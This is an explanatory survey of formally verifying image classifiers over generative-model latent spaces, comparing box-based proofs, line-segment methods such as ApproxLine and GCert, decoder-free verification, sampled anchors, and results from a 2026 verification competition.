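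As Serrano and colleagues acknowledge, the proofs depend on a learned decoder, just as Fijalkow and Gupta's sampling depends on a generator. In the first experiment, the decoder draws only one image for each pair (d, θ), so the infinite set of images has no shadows, worn paint or other cars. Its copies of the training images were also imperfect, with an average structural similarity of 0.82 to the originals, where 1 means identical. If the decoder draws the line 30 centimetres out of place, an accurate estimator will fail the test and an inaccurate one may pass. An audit would be harder here than for digits, since nobody can judge by eye whether a line in a 16 × 16 image is 1.2 or 1.5 metres away.

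### How much of the latent space a box holds

Serrano and colleagues chose a region that corresponded to something on the road. When the latent space is noise, the tester has to choose how large a region around the centre the proof should cover. In *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2021) used a box that extends three standard deviations in each direction. They placed the decoder of a variational autoencoder in front of a classifier of clothing pictures, then ran four search tools and three verifiers on the combined network, limiting each run to one hour.

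The 20 properties could be checked without knowing an image's correct label. One required the classifier to score "sandal" above "shirt" whenever it classified an image as "sneaker". A classifier can satisfy this property while classifying every boot as a sneaker, so proving it shows that the scores are sensible but not that the classifications are right.

Without the decoder, the search tools returned counterexamples that looked like random noise, whereas most of those made with it bore some resemblance to boots, trousers or sandals. To measure how recognisable the images were, Toledo and colleagues passed each one through a larger autoencoder and compared the result with the original. The median similarity was below 0.1 without the decoder and above 0.6 with it. However, the counterexamples made with the decoder tended to score higher than real test images, so the measure partly favours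 the smooth images that autoencoders tend to produce.

One verifier, nnenum, returned 25 proofs, which covered exactly five different properties, assuming that it made no mistakes. Toledo and colleagues ran each of the 20 properties five times, so 25 proofs must involve at least five properties. One of the search tools found 71 counterexamples in its 100 runs on the same composed network. Each property can account for at most five of those, so at least 15 properties were false and nnenum can have proved at most five.

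To get even those proofs, Toledo and colleagues had to use a decoder with two latent numbers and a single hidden layer of 24 units. They dropped the verifiers from their later experiments because the tools did not scale to them. Those experiments included a drone controller and generators with 512 latent numbers. A gradient search found violations of all ten of the controller's properties without a generator, six with an autoencoder and two with a GAN. Nobody proved the remaining eight for the GAN, and the search's failure to find violations is only weak evidence that they hold.

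A box also covers a smaller share of the latent distribution when the latent vectors are longer. If each of the p entries independently falls inside the box's limits with probability q, all of them do so with probability q^p.

| Half-width of the box | 2 entries | 100 entries | 512 entries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 99.5% | 76% | 25% |
| 4 | 99.99% | 99.4% | 97% |
| 5 | 99.9999% | 99.99% | 99.97% |

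Even a complete proof over the box of half-width 3 with 512 entries would leave open a failure probability of up to 75%. Widening the box to 5 reduces that to 0.03%, about the limit that 10,000 passing random draws give at 95% confidence. But the verifier then has to handle a region whose volume is about 10^114 times as large. (Toledo and colleagues say that five standard deviations cover 99.99994% of the distribution, which is right for a single latent number.)

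A ball of radius 5 around the centre contains practically none of the generator's images, because a random vector with 512 entries has a length of about 22.6. Replacing the box with such a ball therefore doesn't solve the problem, even though it leaves out the box's corners.

### Guaranteed bounds along a line

Restricting the latent vectors to a line segment makes it feasible to verify larger networks. A ReLU network bends a segment at only a finite number of points, so the outputs form a chain of straight pieces that a program can compute exactly. But a generator can bend a segment so often that the pieces no longer fit in memory. ApproxLine, the method in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, keeps some pieces exact and merges others into boxes.

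The paper works through a small example. By the time the segment reaches a classifier with two inputs, it has become a chain of four pieces through the points (1, 2), (−1, 3), (−1, 3.5), (1, 4.5) and (3.5, 2). Their weights are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, the share of the original segment that ends up on each piece. ApproxLine then takes these steps:

1. Apply the ReLU layer, which sets negative coordinates to zero. Two pieces bend where they cross zero, which makes six pieces in all.
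2. Replace the first five, which are short and close together, with one box that has corners at (0, 2) and (1, 4.5). Its weight is the sum of theirs, 0.6.
3. Pass the box through the next layer with interval arithmetic, and the remaining piece exactly.
4. Compare the class scores. Class 1 wins everywhere in the box, but the remaining piece contains a point where class 1 scores 2.75 and class 2 scores 3.

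The classifier therefore outputs class 1 on at least 60% of the segment. The last piece is still exact, so the method can also compute the fraction of it classified as class 1 and add that to the total. Merging loses precision only if a box crosses the boundary between two classes.

General-purpose bounds do badly on this task. Any convex region that contains two faces must also contain their pixel-by-pixel average, a double image that the generator would never produce. On MNIST-sized images, two of the more precise convex methods failed to prove anything about 100 segments.

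The main experiment compared ApproxLine with random sampling on segments between pairs of celebrity faces. The decoder had about 74,000 units, and the network that detected attributes such as baldness had about 25,000. ApproxLine bounded the share of each segment on which the detector gave a consistent answer. Its bounds were guaranteed to hold, were less than 0.002 apart on average and took under 30 seconds to compute. Sampling gave Clopper-Pearson intervals with 99.99% confidence and often reached the 60-second limit before its interval was that narrow.

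The comparison favoured ApproxLine. An interval 0.002 wide at 99.99% confidence takes about 3.8 million samples when the true share is near a half, but 95% confidence takes only a quarter as many. Sampling also had to discard its first sample and draw another. The comparison assigned any run that timed out an interval from 0 to 1, although a sample cut off at 60 seconds would still have given a useful interval. Still, the experiment shows that reaching certainty can take as little time as making a very precise estimate.

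In one of the paper's examples, the experimenters moved a face in the direction that adds a moustache. They proved that 30 of the 40 attributes stayed the same along the whole segment. They also proved that the "no beard" output stayed the same on between 83.522% and 83.528% of it, a range of only 0.006 percentage points.

None of these figures bounds the failure probability in δ-correctness. A line segment in a 32-dimensional latent space has probability zero, so a classifier could be right along every segment checked and still be wrong nearly everywhere else.

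### Turning rotation or rain into a straight line

A segment is more useful if it corresponds to a change a tester cares about. In an ordinary latent space, a straight line from a face to its mirror image may change the person's apparent sex along the way. Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, retrain the generator so that one direction gradually changes one thing, such as rotation or whether the eyes are open. Their method, GCert, then passes the segment to an existing verifier.

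On MNIST, GCert with an exact line method took under four seconds per image. For each of 100 digits, Yuan and colleagues recorded the largest rotation within which the classifier's output provably stayed the same. The average was 41° for a network with three fully connected layers and 90° for a deeper one trained on rotated and shifted digits. The proof shows only that the output matches the one for the original image, so a digit counts as robust even if the classifier gives it the same wrong label at every angle.

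For a face-matching network, GCert computed upper and lower bounds on the share of each change's range over which the answer stayed the same. This share was at least 97.6% for turning the head, and between 60.3% and 69.7% for changes to the eyes, such as closing them or adding glasses. On driving scenes of 256 × 128 pixels, a faster, incomplete verifier proved that light rain would not change the steering decision in 97.5% of 500 images, but could prove the same for heavy fog in only 61.7%. The decision may also never change on some of the other 38.3%, because an incomplete verifier can fail to prove a true property.

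The proof about the segment is rigorous, but the claim that the segment contains every rotation up to 30° is empirical. The training penalty discourages sudden jumps but doesn't rule them out. Yuan and colleagues checked 10,000 sampled images and found that all stayed within the stated limits. This is good evidence that the segment contains few unwanted images, but it doesn't show that the segment includes every rotated version. They also say that GCert can't certify a change that the generator never saw in training.

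### Leaving the decoder out

Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, measured how much the decoder slows a verifier down. They took a classifier that labels celebrity faces by sex and tried to prove that its output stayed the same along 100 latent segments on which a face turns from one side to the other. Then they removed the decoder from the calculation by attaching an invertible layer to the classifier's internal features and using that layer's output as the latent space. The verifier can run the layer backwards, from a latent segment to the features, and then only has to check the classifier's last layers.

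| What the verifier handles | Proved | Counterexample | Unknown | Time per proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small decoder and classifier | 61 | 39 | 0 | 6.8 s |
| Deeper decoder and classifier | 64 | 29 | 7 | 22.3 s |
| ResNet-18 decoder and classifier | 0 | 42 | 58 | none |
| Inverted layer and a short final part | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 s |
| Inverted layer and a longer final part | 91 | 9 | 0 | 2.7 s |

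The largest of the three decoders made the sharpest images, but the verifier could not prove anything with it, even though some runs had a limit of 800 seconds. This makes it hard to get both good coverage and a proof, because the generators that make the most convincing images tend to be the largest.

Speed explains only part of the jump from 61 proofs to 99. The small decoder produced 39 counterexamples and the inverted layer only one, so the two methods must be testing different sets of inputs. Some points on a segment in feature space may not correspond to any image. When Hanspal and Lomuscio decoded their method's counterexamples into images, only 34% of those for faces were still misclassified. A short gradient search starting from each counterexample, including the spurious ones, always found a valid one.

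Skipping the early layers also changes what a proof means. If these layers map a 3 and an 8 to the same features, the final layers will give both the same answer. The method will count this as robustness, even though the classifier must be wrong about at least one of the digits.

The method did much worse on boxes than on segments. When all 32 latent entries could vary at once, Hanspal and Lomuscio could prove robustness only up to ±0.01 per entry, and for fewer than 10% of the images. A box that size has a probability of about 7 × 10^−68 even at the centre of a 32-entry Gaussian latent space, where the density is highest, so covering the space with such boxes is infeasible.

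### Random anchors with local proofs

A tester can use random sampling to choose where to prove something, as in Fijalkow and Gupta's (ε, δ)-robustness, instead of trying to cover the latent space. To include correctness, the verifier must prove that every image in the pixel box around each randomly generated image (the anchor) gets the intended label. The share of anchors for which this is false is also a failure probability.

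Suppose the verifier proves 9,300 of 10,000 boxes robust, finds counterexamples in 200 and returns "unknown" for the other 500. Leaving out the 500 would bias the estimated failure rate, because difficult boxes are probably less robust than easy ones. Counting them all as successes gives a failure rate of 2%, and counting them all as failures gives 7%. With a 95% margin for sampling error, the range is about 1.7% to 7.5%.

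The time limits in the 2026 competition give a rough idea of how long these checks take. They average 30 seconds per case for a set of fully connected image classifiers and three minutes for another set of small networks. At those rates, 10,000 checks on one machine would take three and a half days or nearly three weeks, respectively. Testing ten digits separately would take ten times as long. The checks are independent, so 100 machines could finish one digit in 50 minutes to five hours. Plain sampling of 10,000 digits, by comparison, takes seconds.

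A less ambitious claim takes much less time to establish. 299 proofs in a row are enough to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of anchors fail, and they take between two and a half and 15 hours. Getting 299 proofs in a row is harder. Le and Cao measured an average success rate of 54% on MNIST. At that rate, the upper limit on the failure probability would be about 46%, however many anchors the tester drew. The method therefore suits classifiers that developers have trained to be easy to verify.

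Line methods could also be combined with random sampling. The direction and length of a Gaussian vector are independent, so a tester could draw random directions and use a program like ApproxLine to compute the exact share of lengths in each direction at which the classifier is wrong. Averaging these shares would estimate the ordinary failure probability, with no sampling error along each line. The ApproxLine experiments weighted every part of a segment equally, so the program would have to be changed to weight lengths by the distribution of Gaussian vector lengths.

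### Networks that verifiers can handle now

The 2026 competition had 13 tools, up from seven in the previous year's ranking, and 30 sets of test problems. Two people built the runner-up, vibecheck, using the AI coding agent Claude Code for two months. In two of the problem sets, a generator's output feeds into another network. The table compares these two sets with some of the image classifier sets. The last column is each set's total time divided by its number of cases.

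| Problem set | Network | Parameters | Inputs | Average limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cGAN | generator and discriminator | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 17 min |
| LinearizeNN | generator and aircraft controller | 203,000 | 4 | 15 min |
| CIFAR-100 | image classifier | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s |
| ViT | small vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s |
| VGGNet16 | ImageNet classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 20 min |

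A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the VGGNet16 cases change only one pixel, and the transformer cases change each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range. The two sets with generators allow larger visible changes but have only four or five inputs. Verifying a digit classifier with a GAN that takes 64 numbers as input is well outside the range of these cases.

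The cGAN problems are the closest to the composed network in this subject. The generator takes a distance and four noise numbers and draws a road scene with a vehicle at that distance. A second network then estimates the distance from the picture. The task in each case is to determine whether the estimate stays in a slightly wider range around the requested distance when all five inputs are confined to small ranges. Even a proof for every case would therefore cover only small pieces of the latent space. The second network was also the discriminator in the generator's training, so a proof shows that the two agree, but they could share a mistake.

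In LinearizeNN, the second network is a controller that keeps an aircraft on a taxiway, so this is closer to testing an independent system. Two of the four inputs describe the aircraft's position and heading, and the other two vary the scene. The property compares the controller with a linear approximation of it, within a margin of error, so it doesn't require the steering to be correct either.

The tools are improving. In 2025, the α,β-CROWN team reported that a new way of discarding settled parts of a region cut the running time by more than half on one family of control problems. But a speedup of that size allows only about one more round of splitting in the same time, and halving each of 64 latent entries once takes 64 rounds. Diffusion models are harder still, because a verifier would have to pass its bounds through every denoising step.
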